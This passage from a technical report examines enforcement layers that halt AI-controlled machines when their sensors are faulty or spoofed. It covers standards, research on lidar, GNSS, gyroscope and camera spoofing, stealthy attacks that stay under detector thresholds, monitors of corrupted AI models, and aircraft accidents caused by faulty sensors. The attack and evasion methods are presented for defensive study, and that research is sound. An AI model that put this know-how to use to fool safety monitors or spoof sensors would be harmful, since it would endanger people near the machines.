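A category 1 stop can fail if the controller relies on the faulty sensor. If the encoder is frozen at 1.5 m/s, a controller that removes power only at zero speed will never remove it. The controller may also brake too hard, because the vehicle does not appear to be slowing down. A time limit solves the first problem. Braking should take 0.75 seconds, so the enforcement layer can cut the power after one second regardless of the encoder reading.

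A category 2 stop depends on sensors while the machine stands still. If the encoder in the robot arm's shoulder freezes, the controller cannot detect that the arm is sagging. The enforcement layer then needs a second position sensor or must apply a mechanical brake.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

A car that loses drive power in the fast lane coasts among traffic and eventually blocks the lane. SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, therefore uses the concept of a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 3 system can ask a person to take over, while a Level 4 system must reach the minimal risk condition without help. For example, a Level 4 taxi with ice on its lidar might use its other sensors to leave the fast lane and park on the hard shoulder. J3016 defines the terms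 but does not prescribe where a particular vehicle must stop.

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, allows a stop in the lane. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car slows with its hazard lights on, normally at no more than 4 m/s². From 30 m/s, that takes at least 7.5 seconds and 113 m, and the car ends up stationary in a traffic lane. The hard shoulder is a better place to stop, but reaching it requires sensors that cover the lanes in between. If one of those sensors has failed, changing lanes may be more dangerous than stopping in the current lane.

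A drone that cuts its motors at a height of 30 m hits the ground about 2.5 seconds later at 24 m/s. Landing under control and then cutting the power is closer to a category 1 stop. Hovering can also be unsafe, because an attacker who spoofs satellite navigation can steer a drone that relies on it to hold its position. A trusted controller could ignore the satellites, keep the drone level with inertial sensors and descend using a barometer, although the wind would carry it sideways. If those sensors fail too, a parachute may be the only option.

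A two-legged robot that loses power collapses within about a second. It can stand still only by balancing continuously, as in a category 2 stop, and it can cut the power safely only after it has sat or knelt down. Both require an accurate tilt reading, so if the inertial sensor gives a false one, the robot may fall whichever stop the enforcement layer chooses. A falling robot 1.7 m tall can hit someone at least 1.7 m away, so the operator has to protect people by keeping them farther back than that.

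The other machine that Nesti and colleagues tested, an inverted pendulum, has the same problem on a small scale. The trusted controller keeps the pendulum upright instead of halting it. The monitor calculates an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the trusted controller should be able to recover. The trusted controller takes over at 1 and returns control to the AI only when the index falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching between the two. When someone pushed the pendulum, the trusted controller took over and restored its balance. As on the rover, both the monitor and the trusted controller would act on a false reading, here from the encoders that measure the pendulum's angles.

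### Carrying on with fewer sensors

A machine can continue at reduced speed on the sensors that are still trustworthy instead of halting. de Niz gives the example of a vehicle that can brake at 10 m/s² and has a lidar with a range of 20 m and a sonar with a range of 5 m. Stopping from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), so the vehicle can stop within the lidar's range from 20 m/s and within the sonar's from 10 m/s. If the lidar fails, the vehicle brakes at full force until it is below 10 m/s and then continues on the sonar.

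These figures leave no time to detect the failure. At 20 m/s, the last good lidar scan showed 20 m of clear road. Slowing to 10 m/s uses 15 m, and the sonar covers the remaining 5 m. If detection takes a tenth of a second, the vehicle travels another 2 m before it brakes, and it could hit, at about 6 m/s, an obstacle just beyond the clear road. To prevent this, the designer has to reduce the vehicle's top speed to 19 m/s, even when the sensors are working. A one-second delay would reduce it to about 12 m/s.

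The plan also assumes that the vehicle can identify which sensor has failed, but two conflicting readings alone are not enough to do this. If the lidar shows a clear road and the sonar shows an obstacle, the safer choice is to act on the obstacle, but an attacker can then stop the vehicle by spoofing either sensor.

A remedy based on a wrong diagnosis can do harm. Darvishi (2026), in *From Sensors to Silicon*, separates three tasks: detecting a problem, estimating its cause and choosing a remedy. A fall in an AI model's confidence may come from a drifting sensor, unfamiliar surroundings, malicious software or an overheated chip. Switching to another sensor helps with a drifting sensor but not with malicious software. The proposed controller rejects remedies that would break preset limits on delay, energy use, quality or remaining risk. After applying a remedy, it checks whether it worked.

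If no trustworthy sensor remains, the machine can still stop by using a model of its motion to predict its current state from the last trusted one. The recovery methods of Zhang and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues, described earlier, start from such predictions. For the warehouse vehicle, braking that is 10% weaker than the model predicts adds only about 6 cm to the stopping distance. Continuing to drive this way is much riskier, because small speed errors soon add up to a large position error.

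A halt is usually the better choice for the warehouse vehicle, because it can stop quickly and stay there safely. Degraded operation is more useful for a car in the fast lane or a drone over a crowd, which may be able to reach a safer place to stop within a few hundred metres. It is still sensible to limit the time or distance of degraded operation, because an operator short of working lidars could otherwise run whole shifts on the back-up sensor.

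### Restarting

A machine should not start moving again just because an alarm has cleared. Under IEC 60204-1, resetting an emergency stop only permits a restart and must not cause one. UN Regulation No. 157 is stricter in one respect. After the car has stopped itself in this way, automated driving stays unavailable until the next engine start. On the rover, the speed limits lift by themselves as an obstacle recedes, but an operator has to acknowledge a full safety stop before the AI can resume control.

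Pressing a button does not show that the sensor works. If a spoofer caused the halt and then paused, every reading will look normal. A stronger check would compare the suspect sensor's reading with an independent measurement, such as the known distance between two floor marks. Ye points out that each needless halt also adds a manual investigation and restart, which create new opportunities for human error.

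A driverless car has nobody on board to do this work. Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in effect since 30 October 2026, require the operator to send staff to an immobilised driverless vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). The guide's compiler prepared it using language models and describes it as non-authoritative.

### Laws, standards and drafts

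The documents that govern these halts differ in legal force. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law, permit or contract makes them binding. In China, GB standards are mandatory and GB/T standards are only recommended.

| Document | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13849-1, machine controls | Voluntary standard | Current edition published in 2023 |
| ISO 10218, industrial robots | Voluntary standard | Revised in 2025 |
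| ISO 25785-1, robots that balance actively | Draft standard | Still being drafted in 2025 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law | Adopted in 2023; due to apply from 20 January 2027 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, automated driving | International rules, applied by individual countries | Amendments planned |
| GB 44721-2026, automated driving in China | Mandatory national standard | Issued on 30 July 2026; due to apply from 1 July 2027 |

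ISO 13849-1 sets the most precise requirements for sensors that fail on their own, because each performance level corresponds to a rate of dangerous failures. That rate does not account for spoofing. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 added cybersecurity requirements for industrial robots where an attack could affect safety. ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover industrial mobile robots that have to balance, including legged ones, but it is still a draft, so makers cannot yet certify their robots to it.

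The EU Machinery Regulation addresses corrupted inputs more directly. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard, and manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data from accidental or deliberate corruption. Aiming a laser at a lidar is arguably a foreseeable malicious attempt, although it corrupts no stored data. The regulation also says that the failure of a wireless connection must not create a hazard. This does not mean the machine must always stop when the connection fails, since stopping may itself be the hazard. Driverless cars fall under a separate EU law on type approval, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which remains in force as amended.

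The UN rules on automated driving are still developing. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, in September 2026 a UN working party adopted non-binding guidance on interpreting them. In November, China, the EU, the United States and four other governments proposed further work on the rules themselves, with final draft amendments due by January 2029.

China's standard aims for a Level 3 vehicle to stop at the roadside and a Level 4 vehicle to stop in a safe area, in both cases without obstructing traffic. Sun Hang, one of its drafters, explained this goal in an interview with the Xinhua news agency, reported by 唐 (2026) in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*. A car that has lost a main sensor can meet the goal only if its other sensors still cover the lanes it has to cross, so the goal implies a need for redundant sensors.

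Lost communication became a pressing issue in March 2026, when a broken cloud link left dozens of driverless taxis stationary on main roads in Wuhan. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that a draft of the standard completed that June required the on-board system to respond appropriately by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The draft also barred Level 4 systems from relying on remote assistance for the driving task and required manufacturers to specify how they would reduce the risk from system failures, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Models already approved would have until 1 August 2028 to comply. TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance.

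Limits on false halts are clearest in the process industries. As Ye explains, their functional-safety standard, IEC 61511, requires designers to specify a maximum allowable rate of false halts, or "spurious trips", for each safety function. The standard gives no formula for calculating this rate, and safety engineers often ignore the requirement. By contrast, the performance levels in ISO 13849-1 count only dangerous failures, so a warehouse vehicle that halts needlessly every hour could still qualify for the highest level. Ye warns that frequent spurious trips undermine operators' trust and may lead them to bypass the safety function, sometimes permanently.

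## Experiments with spoofed sensors and detectors

Researchers usually test a detector by launching some attacks and counting how many raise an alarm. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues showed in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016) that this count can be misleading. They worked on a room-sized water-treatment plant in which one stage controls the water's acidity. When the pH sensor reads above 7.05, a controller starts a pump that adds hydrochloric acid, and it stops the pump when the reading falls below 6.95. Water with a pH below 5 damages the plant's filter membranes and pipes.

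One attack made the sensor report a high pH, so the pump kept running. Both a single-sample test and a CUSUM test raised an alarm. In another attack, the pump kept running after it was commanded to stop but reported that it had stopped, and only the CUSUM test detected this. The CUSUM test also detected several random attacks, which gave it a detection rate of 100%.

The attacker did not try to hide in any of these attacks. A stealthy attacker adjusts the false readings to stay just below whatever threshold the operator sets, so the detection rate is zero at every threshold, even for a good detector.

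Urbina and colleagues therefore measure damage instead of detections. For each threshold, they calculate how far an undetected attacker can push a critical quantity, such as the pH, per unit of time, and plot this against the mean time between false alarms. If two detectors raise false alarms equally often, the better one allows an undetected attacker to change that quantity less per unit of time.

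They prefer to measure false alarms by the time between them rather than as a percentage of decisions, because the same percentage means more frequent false alarms when the detector decides more often. At a rate of 0.1%, a detector that makes ten decisions a second gives a false alarm about every 100 seconds, while one that makes one decision a minute gives a false alarm about every 17 hours.

### The acid and the tank

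The CUSUM's usefulness against the adaptive attacker depended on its model of the plant. When the model was linear, the attacker could bring the pH below 5 in less than three minutes without an alarm. The best nonlinear model delayed this to more than five minutes but could not prevent it. The extra time helps only if something else checks the water in the meantime, because the attack never triggers the detector. These results also come from settings that give a false alarm about every two minutes, which is far too often for a check that halts a machine.

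The second target was a water tank, whose behaviour is much easier to predict. The controller closes the inlet when the level sensor reads 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m. The attacker reports a level that rises more slowly than the real one. If the real level is more than 0.3 m above the reported level when the reported level reaches 0.8 m, the tank overflows.

Urbina and colleagues compared the tests using 20 undetected attacks that lasted about 40 minutes each. Under the single-sample test, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. A CUSUM that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented any spill. In the earlier analysis, too, a patient attacker could do much less without being detected under a CUSUM than under a fixed limit.

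The figure of 170 minutes is rough because it comes from only about three false alarms in eight hours of operation without attacks. Three false alarms in a shift may be acceptable if an operator only has to look at a screen, but they would be a serious nuisance if each one stopped a vehicle. The operator could raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but if it were set too high, the attacker could again flood the floor.

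Urbina and colleagues also used recordings from a working American water utility with more than 100 controllers. The CUSUM again left the attacker less room to falsify signals undetected. Predicting each signal from a closely related one as well as from its own past reduced that room further, provided that the attacker controlled only one of the two signals.

In simulated attacks on a power grid's frequency control, a controller that kept correcting for as long as an error persisted eventually cancelled the effect of an undetected attack on the actuators. It did not counteract false sensor readings, because it was correcting towards the wrong value.

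A working plant produces realistic false alarms, but researchers can't attack it. They can run any attack in a simulation, where the false alarms depend on the noise the programmer chose. A laboratory plant falls between the two. Most trials of spoofed sensors on vehicles and drones resemble the laboratory plant or the simulation, so they provide much better evidence about attacks than about false halts.

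### Satellite positioning

A spoofer that shifts every drone in a swarm by the same distance leaves their formation intact, so the drones can't detect the spoofing by comparing positions. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) instead uses the fact that the false signals come from a nearby transmitter, not from satellites thousands of kilometres away. The distances and frequencies measured by drones in different places therefore differ in ways that don't fit the real satellites.

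In simulations with 0.3 m of noise in the distance measurements, an existing CUSUM-based method left a small part of the map uncovered, and the new test left none at one of the times examined. With 1 m of noise, three versions of the existing method left between 1.36 and 5.47 km² uncovered, while the new test left a single grid cell.

The evidence weakens with the square of the transmitter's distance and grows with the fourth power of the swarm's width. A swarm 300 m wide therefore provides about 123 times as much evidence as one 90 m wide. By the same rule, two antennas a metre apart on a single drone would provide almost none.

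A single vehicle has to compare the satellite position with its other sensors, and an attacker can exploit the way it combines them. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) showed this with FusionRipper, an attack they tested on recorded data from real drives. The target software combined satellite, lidar and inertial data, giving more weight to sources that seemed more certain. When the other sources were temporarily uncertain, a false satellite position could gain enough weight for the error to grow instead of being corrected. Given two minutes and the best settings, the attack took the simulated vehicle off the road in at least 97% of attempts.

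The attack makes the vehicle's estimated position disagree with the lane markings that its camera sees. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) built a detector for this disagreement and used it to stop the vehicle within its lane. They reported 100% detection and no false positives on recorded drives. This is a good result for the enforcement layer because the check uses the camera, which satellite spoofing does not affect. But the check works only where there are lane markings, which a warehouse floor may lack.

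*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) lists test equipment ranging from hobbyist radios to commercial signal simulators. It also notes that data covering varied spoofing attacks is scarce and that learned detectors are difficult to validate in real flight. A detection rate measured on a bench may therefore be much higher than the rate the same detector would achieve on a drone in gusty wind.

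### Inertial sensors

In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), Son, Shin and colleagues tested 15 gyroscope models and found seven that resonated when exposed to sound. They then used sound to attack two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes. One lost control and crashed shortly after the sound began.

A spoofed gyroscope reports rotation that the motors did not cause. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018) developed control invariants, a check for this kind of mismatch. It predicts the vehicle's movement from its physical properties and its control program, then adds up the prediction errors over a short window. The researchers applied it to eleven drones and ground rovers, and it detected attacks on sensors, motor commands and the controller's settings.

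A detector that resets its error total with each new time window gives an attacker a new allowance of undetected error each time. SAVIOR (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a nonlinear model and a cumulative sum (CUSUM), and was tested on both aerial and ground vehicles. The change matters most against a stealthy attack. Fast detection matters more when the attack is violent, like the sound that brought down the drone, because a drone that starts to tumble may have less than a second to recover.

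### Lidar on a moving car

Until recently, lidar attacks worked mainly in laboratories or against vehicles moving at walking pace. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), attacked a car travelling at up to 60 km/h on a private road. The car made four passes at each of six speeds past a person standing 2 m from the lane. A roadside laser disrupted the lidar's view of the person to make the recognition software miss them.

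The table gives the results at 60 km/h for two commercial lidars.

| Distance to the person | Horizon: found without attack | Horizon: attack success | AT128: found without attack | AT128: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

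A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 m to stop, even with no reaction time. On the Livox Horizon, the attack hid the person almost completely up to that point, so a car that relied on this lidar alone would have begun braking too late.

The results for the Hesai AT128 are less clear. At 20–30 m, the attack succeeded half the time, but the software also missed the person about half the time without an attack, so this result is not evidence that the attack worked at that distance. The evidence is stronger at 40 m and beyond, where the software found the person in 70 to 100% of cases without an attack and the attack succeeded every time.

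Sato and colleagues then attacked a small self-driving vehicle that ran Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable mock car, but under attack it drove into the mock car at no more than 5 km/h. In another test, a spoofed wall caused a false halt, stopping the vehicle from 15 km/h and keeping it stationary for as long as the attack continued.

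A false halt is easier to cause than a collision in that the attack can be brief. Sato and colleagues note that a false wall may trigger hard braking even if it appears in only a few scans. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on vehicles, removing an object from the sensor data leads to a collision only if the attack is nearly continuous and the vehicle relies mainly on its lidar when it combines sensor data. A radar that can trigger braking by itself would prevent such a collision, but not the false halt.

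The false wall, however, required an older lidar with a predictable scan. Newer lidars vary their timing, which defeats this kind of injection, although attackers can still remove objects from the scan.

In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) added and removed lidar points in 195 recorded drives and tested nine recognition models on the altered data. Models that scored higher on ordinary benchmarks coped better with removed objects but were more likely to accept false cars. Across the models, robustness to removed objects was strongly negatively correlated with robustness to false ones (R² = 0.87).

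Researchers traced the weakness to a common training method that inserts recorded objects into other scenes. A more accurate model may therefore miss fewer obstacles under attack but cause more false halts. The attacks were digital, though, and nine models are a small sample.

### Detecting a spoofed lidar

The attack that hides a person replaces orderly lidar points with random scatter. Sato and colleagues expect this scatter to be easy to detect, for example by measuring how disordered the points are, and suggest slowing down when it appears. They did not test such a detector. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) seems to contradict them, because it describes the false points as statistically indistinguishable from genuine ones in the finished point cloud.

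The two positions are compatible if they refer to different tasks. Software that reconstructs the scene has to identify which points are real, and the point cloud may not contain enough information for that. The enforcement layer only has to detect that part of the view has turned into noise in order to halt the machine. It is harder to determine how often heavy rain, dust or steam would look similar, and doing so would take many hours of driving in bad conditions.

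A lidar's raw signal contains more information than the points it outputs. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) covers detection as well as attacks. Nagata and colleagues describe a waveform-based method from the same line of research as effective but hard to deploy, because commercial lidars typically don't provide the raw signal.

Their own detector, ISD-SLAM, protects the vehicle's position estimate using only standard sensors. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) had shown that an attacker could disturb this estimate enough to force a vehicle off the road. ISD-SLAM computes a score that combines the comparison of speeds described earlier with a similar comparison of direction. When the score exceeds a threshold, the software discards the lidar position and navigates by the wheel and inertial sensors. It restarts the lidar-based estimate once the attack ends.

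Nagata and colleagues tested the attack with simulated spoofers at 100 places along each of three recorded routes, and also in the real world. They report that the detector recognised the resulting position errors with more than 90% accuracy. This is encouraging for a detector that needs no extra hardware, but the accuracy figure combines missed attacks and false alarms.

A vehicle with frequent false alarms could not halt at every one, but it might be able to switch to other sensors briefly. The switch would have to be brief because position errors build up whenever a vehicle navigates by wheel and inertial sensors alone. Nagata and colleagues cite an estimate that an error of 0.29 m may be enough for a car to leave its lane on an ordinary road.

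### Cameras

An attacker can deceive a camera without touching it by showing it a picture. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) displayed images of objects for a split second to two commercial driver-assistance systems, the Mobileye 630 and the one in a Tesla Model X. Both systems treated the depicted objects as real.

A projected image of a pedestrian has no depth, and its brightness and surface texture don't fit the scene. Nassi and colleagues trained four small neural networks to assess an object's light, surface, depth and context, and combined their outputs. The combined detector recognised 99.4% of the false objects in their tests and raised no false alarms.

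The method needs only the camera, so it suits machines without a lidar. If the machine has a lidar, comparing the camera with the lidar is simpler, because a flat image on the road returns no echo from where the pedestrian should be. But the enforcement layer can't ignore every object that only the camera detects, because the lidar may be the sensor under attack.

### Checks that send out a signal

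Unlike the detectors above, which compare incoming readings, an active check changes the machine's own signal and looks for the expected response. For example, a sensor that measures distance by sending out pulses can skip a few at random. If an echo arrives anyway, it must have come from another source.

Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2015) built PyCRA on this principle and tested it on magnetic sensors like those that measure wheel speed, and on radio tags. A year later, *Sampling Race*, a rebuttal by Shin, Son and colleagues, showed that an attacker whose equipment reacts faster than the sensor takes its readings can detect the silence and stop transmitting before the sensor checks. The defender can take readings more often, but the attacker can too, and the defender has to buy faster electronics for every machine.

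Many newer lidars contain something similar, although manufacturers added it to prevent interference between lidars. Some vary the timing of their pulses. Others use pulse fingerprinting, in which the lidar sends pulses with a particular gap between them and rejects echoes with a different gap.

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023) measured spoofing on newer lidars. Sato and colleagues reported that its removal attack worked despite random timing but had much less effect on lidars with fingerprinting. In their own tests on two lidars with fingerprinting, it removed at most about 20% of the points in the target area. An attack adapted to the fingerprinting removed 96% on one and 100% on the other.

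The protection was still useful because it made the attack harder and narrowed the area it could cover. When the attacker widened the target area from 20 to 60 degrees, the removal rate on one lidar fell from 96% to 38%. A more complex fingerprint would be harder to match, but it would either need more laser power, which could endanger people's eyes, or shorten the lidar's range.

Physical watermarking, the random signal in the commands described earlier, applies the same idea to the machine's movement. If the warehouse vehicle's controller randomly raises or lowers the commanded speed by 0.05 m/s at every reading, and the vehicle follows, genuine encoder readings will contain the same pattern, but a recording from yesterday will not. With noise of 0.05 m/s, the difference between the two reaches five standard deviations after about 25 readings, or 2.5 seconds. A watermark of 0.01 m/s would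 disturb the load less but take about a minute to reach the same difference.

*A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) mentions a proposal to use the method on sensors' own signals too, by adding a changing watermark to lidar signals.

Rubio-Hernán and colleagues (2016) showed that an attacker who can observe both the commands and the readings can defeat a watermark on commands. The attacker learns how the machine responds, then includes the right pattern in the false readings. Adding a constant 0.3 m/s to genuine readings is a simpler attack that also evades the check, because the pattern is still there. Watermarking is therefore most useful against replayed recordings and frozen sensors, and it has to run alongside an ordinary residual test.

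### Monitors of the AI and monitors of its sensors

An edge AI system can also fail because the AI itself is corrupted. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) describes a small hardware monitor for this problem. The monitor tracks eight numbers for each decision, including the average brightness of the input, the largest internal signal at one stage and the AI's confidence. It flags the decision if any of these numbers leaves the range recorded during normal operation.

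The monitor runs on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits. It produces a decision in two clock cycles, or about 15 nanoseconds at its top speed, and the whole chip uses an estimated 151 milliwatts. The tests used an AI model that sorts small images into ten classes, with random bits flipped in its stored weights to corrupt it.

| What the monitor saw | Decisions flagged |
|---|---|
| Healthy model, normal images | 1.03% |
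| Corrupted weights, accuracy unchanged | 1.0–1.1% |
| Corrupted weights, accuracy down by 50 to 74 percentage points | 66.5–100% |
| Images with severely altered contrast | 76.2% |
| Images with severe artificial fog | 15.3% |
| Photographs of house numbers, a kind of image the model was not trained on | 13.6% |
| Images altered to deceive the model, by two methods | 1.3% and 16.1% |

(The results for corrupted weights are for the model's standard 32-bit version.)

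The monitor did not flag harmless corruption, so it would not halt a machine for every flipped bit. But it missed most of the unusual and deceptive images. It would probably also miss a spoofed lidar scan that resembles an ordinary empty aisle, since the AI would process the scan normally.

Halting on every flag would cause too many false halts at a flag rate of 1%, so Sateesan and Dushku raise an alarm only when two of the last three decisions are flagged. At ten decisions a second, this would still give a false alarm about every eight minutes if flags on a healthy machine were independent. They calculate that requiring four of the last six would give one false alarm in 9.2 million decisions, or about one every 11 days. This rule would have a 93.6% chance of catching the least obvious harmful corruption within 12 decisions.

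The assumption of independence is doubtful for a moving machine. Successive camera images show nearly the same scene, so if one is hard for the AI, the next five probably are too. Sateesan and Dushku call for tests on recordings in their original order. Their prototype calculates the eight numbers on an ordinary processor alongside the AI and uses the FPGA only for the decision. An attacker who controls that processor could send the monitor normal values, a case Sateesan and Dushku exclude.

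Other on-board monitors examine the data that reaches the AI. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. INDRA learns the normal pattern of messages on a car's internal network. It detected more than 80% of attacks of many kinds, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. Its successor, LATTE, raises fewer false alarms, occupies 1.4 megabytes and takes 193 microseconds per check. A monitor that detects unusual lidar data needs 98 kilobytes of memory and was 90.2% accurate, compared with 85.1% for an earlier method that needed more than ten times the memory.

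Memory and speed are therefore no longer much of an obstacle to running such checks on board, but false alarms still are. Using both types of monitor makes sense because corrupted weights may not show up in the sensor data, nor spoofed data in the AI's computation. But each monitor adds its own false alarms, so the designer has to divide the permitted number of false alarms between them.

### How long a trial has to run

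Several of these detectors raised no false alarms in their tests, but they could still raise some in the future. If false halts occur at a steady average rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. After T hours without a false halt, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is therefore about 3/T per hour.

The next table applies the rule to trials of different lengths, assuming that a detector ran throughout each trial on a healthy machine without a false halt.

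| Length of trial | The true average could still be one false halt every |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes, the approximate total for one set of Sato and colleagues' 24 runs | 80 seconds |
| 65 minutes, all 195 drives in *ATLAS* | 22 minutes |
| 8 hours, the attack-free run with the water tank | 2.7 hours |
| 30 days without a break | 10 days |

These trials were long enough to study attacks, their main purpose, but too short to show that a detector is fit to halt a machine in daily use. To show with 95% confidence that the false-halt rate is at most one per 5,000 vehicle-hours, the rate of detector B in the earlier fleet example, an operator needs 15,000 vehicle-hours without a false halt. That would take 20 months with one vehicle running day and night, or just over six days with 100 vehicles.

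Six days may still be misleading because the rate isn't steady. If it doesn't rain that week, the trial provides no information about wet floors, even with 100 vehicles. The operator has to include in the trial the ramps, loads and weather likely to cause trouble.

The bound rises to about 4.7/T if one false halt occurs during the trial and about 7.8/T if three occur. So the three false alarms in eight hours at the water tank are compatible with a true average of about one an hour.

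Small numbers of attacks cause the same difficulty. Sato and colleagues drove past the person four times at 60 km/h with each attack. A detector that had caught the attack on all four runs could still miss just over half of such attacks over many more runs. The many scans within each run add little evidence, because they share the same aim, light and road.

An operator can collect the necessary hours of operating data cheaply by installing the enforcement layer with its halt output disconnected. The machines keep working under their existing protection while the layer records every halt it would have made. If the software also stores the scores, engineers can calculate how many false halts a different threshold would have caused. They then need to test their chosen threshold on new recordings, because a threshold picked to suit one month's recordings will look better on that month than on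 the next.

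## Accident investigations of faulty and spoofed sensors

Accident investigators start from the harm and work back through recorded data to the false reading, the check that should have caught it and what the machine did next. Seven accidents between 2008 and 2019, six involving airliners and one a Mars lander, show several ways a check can fail. None involved an attacker. None of the machines used AI; all seven ran on fixed rules written by engineers. An enforcement layer would also follow fixed rules, so the cases are relevant to its design, but they are not evidence of how an AI would respond to the same readings.

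Four of the accidents began with false readings of the angle of attack, the angle between an aircraft's wing and the oncoming air. The angle is about two degrees in cruise. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Small vanes on the sides of the fuselage measure the angle.

### Automation that used a single sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX has two of these vanes, one on each side. Its maneuvering characteristics augmentation system (MCAS) pushes the nose down when the angle of attack is too large. At the time of the accidents, MCAS relied on only one vane.

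On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the angle-of-attack vane read about 21 degrees too high because of a calibration error. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew lost control, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. Bellamy (2019) reports that Indonesia's investigators blamed a combination of the faulty vane, design flaws in MCAS, weak oversight of its certification, and gaps in pilot training and fault reporting.

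In effect, the crew was the only check on the vane. Boeing followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. An alert for disagreement between the two vanes did not work on their aircraft.

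Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed less than five months later, killing all 157 people on board. Soon after take-off, one vane read 74.5 degrees while the other read about 15. Investigators agree that the false 74.5-degree reading activated MCAS but disagree about what caused that reading. Ethiopia's report attributes it to electrical problems dating from the aircraft's production. The United States' National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the vane had broken off after hitting an object, most likely a bird. France's accident investigation bureau, BEA (2023), also refers to the vane breaking. It agreed with Ethiopia's conclusions about MCAS but wanted more analysis of what the crew did before MCAS activated.

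Comparing the two angle-of-attack vanes would have detected the fault on both flights, whatever its cause. Boeing's revised software keeps MCAS off if the vanes differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The difference was about four times that limit on the Lion Air flight and more than ten times on the Ethiopian one. The software doesn't have to identify which vane is wrong, because the aircraft can fly without MCAS.

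A Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 had a similar weakness in its autothrottle, which controls engine power. As flight 1951 approached Amsterdam in February 2009, the reading from its left radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, suddenly fell from 1,950 feet to −8 feet. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the autothrottle accepted this reading as valid and reduced power as if the aircraft were about to touch down. Meanwhile, the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the approach path, so the aircraft lost speed. The crew added power only when the stall warning began, just below 500 feet, and the aircraft crashed, killing nine people.

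A simple comparison with the aircraft's second radio altimeter could have exposed the false height. So could a simple check on the rate of change, because no airliner can descend almost 600 m in an instant. The crew also had some evidence of the fault, because the false height had already set off several audible warnings.

Flight Safety Foundation reports that the Board attributed the accident to "a convergence of circumstances", including air traffic control bringing the aircraft in high and close to the runway and the crew not abandoning the approach. AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed Boeing 737, Investigators Say* reports that after the crash the Board urged Boeing to stress its advice against using the autopilot and autothrottle for an approach with a faulty radio altimeter. A crew can follow this advice only if it has recognised the fault.

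### Spikes that passed a filter

Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, had three angle-of-attack vanes, each connected to its own air-data unit. On 7 October 2008, at 37,000 feet, one unit began sending false values labelled as valid. The recorded angle jumped from 2.1 to 50.6 degrees and back within seconds. The vane itself and the other two units worked normally throughout, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

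The flight computers did compare the three angles. ATSB describes how they handled a false reading from vane 1 or 2:

1. They compared each angle with the middle one of the three, 25 times a second. If one stayed too far from it for more than a second, they ignored that air-data unit for the rest of the flight.
2. As soon as vane 1 or 2 deviated too far, they stopped using the current readings and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
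3. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they took the average of vanes 1 and 2 for one sample. They did not compare this sample with vane 3 or limit how far it could jump.
4. They then returned to normal operation, which used the same average but limited its rate of change.

A single short spike was harmless because it ended before step 3. The accident required two spikes, one lasting less than a second and another present exactly 1.2 seconds after the first began. The average was then (50.6 + 2.3) / 2, or about 26 degrees. The computers treated this as a near-stall and moved the elevators 10 degrees to push the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots could not control the aircraft's pitch.

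The pitch-down threw most people not wearing seat belts against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve of these people had serious injuries. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

Taking the middle value of the three vanes would have removed the spikes. Airbus had avoided that method because vanes 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side. Both can read wrongly when the aircraft flies slightly sideways, and the middle value would then be wrong even if vane 1 was correct. The method Airbus chose protected against this shared error but left the system vulnerable to a fault in a single unit. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests did not reveal this weakness.

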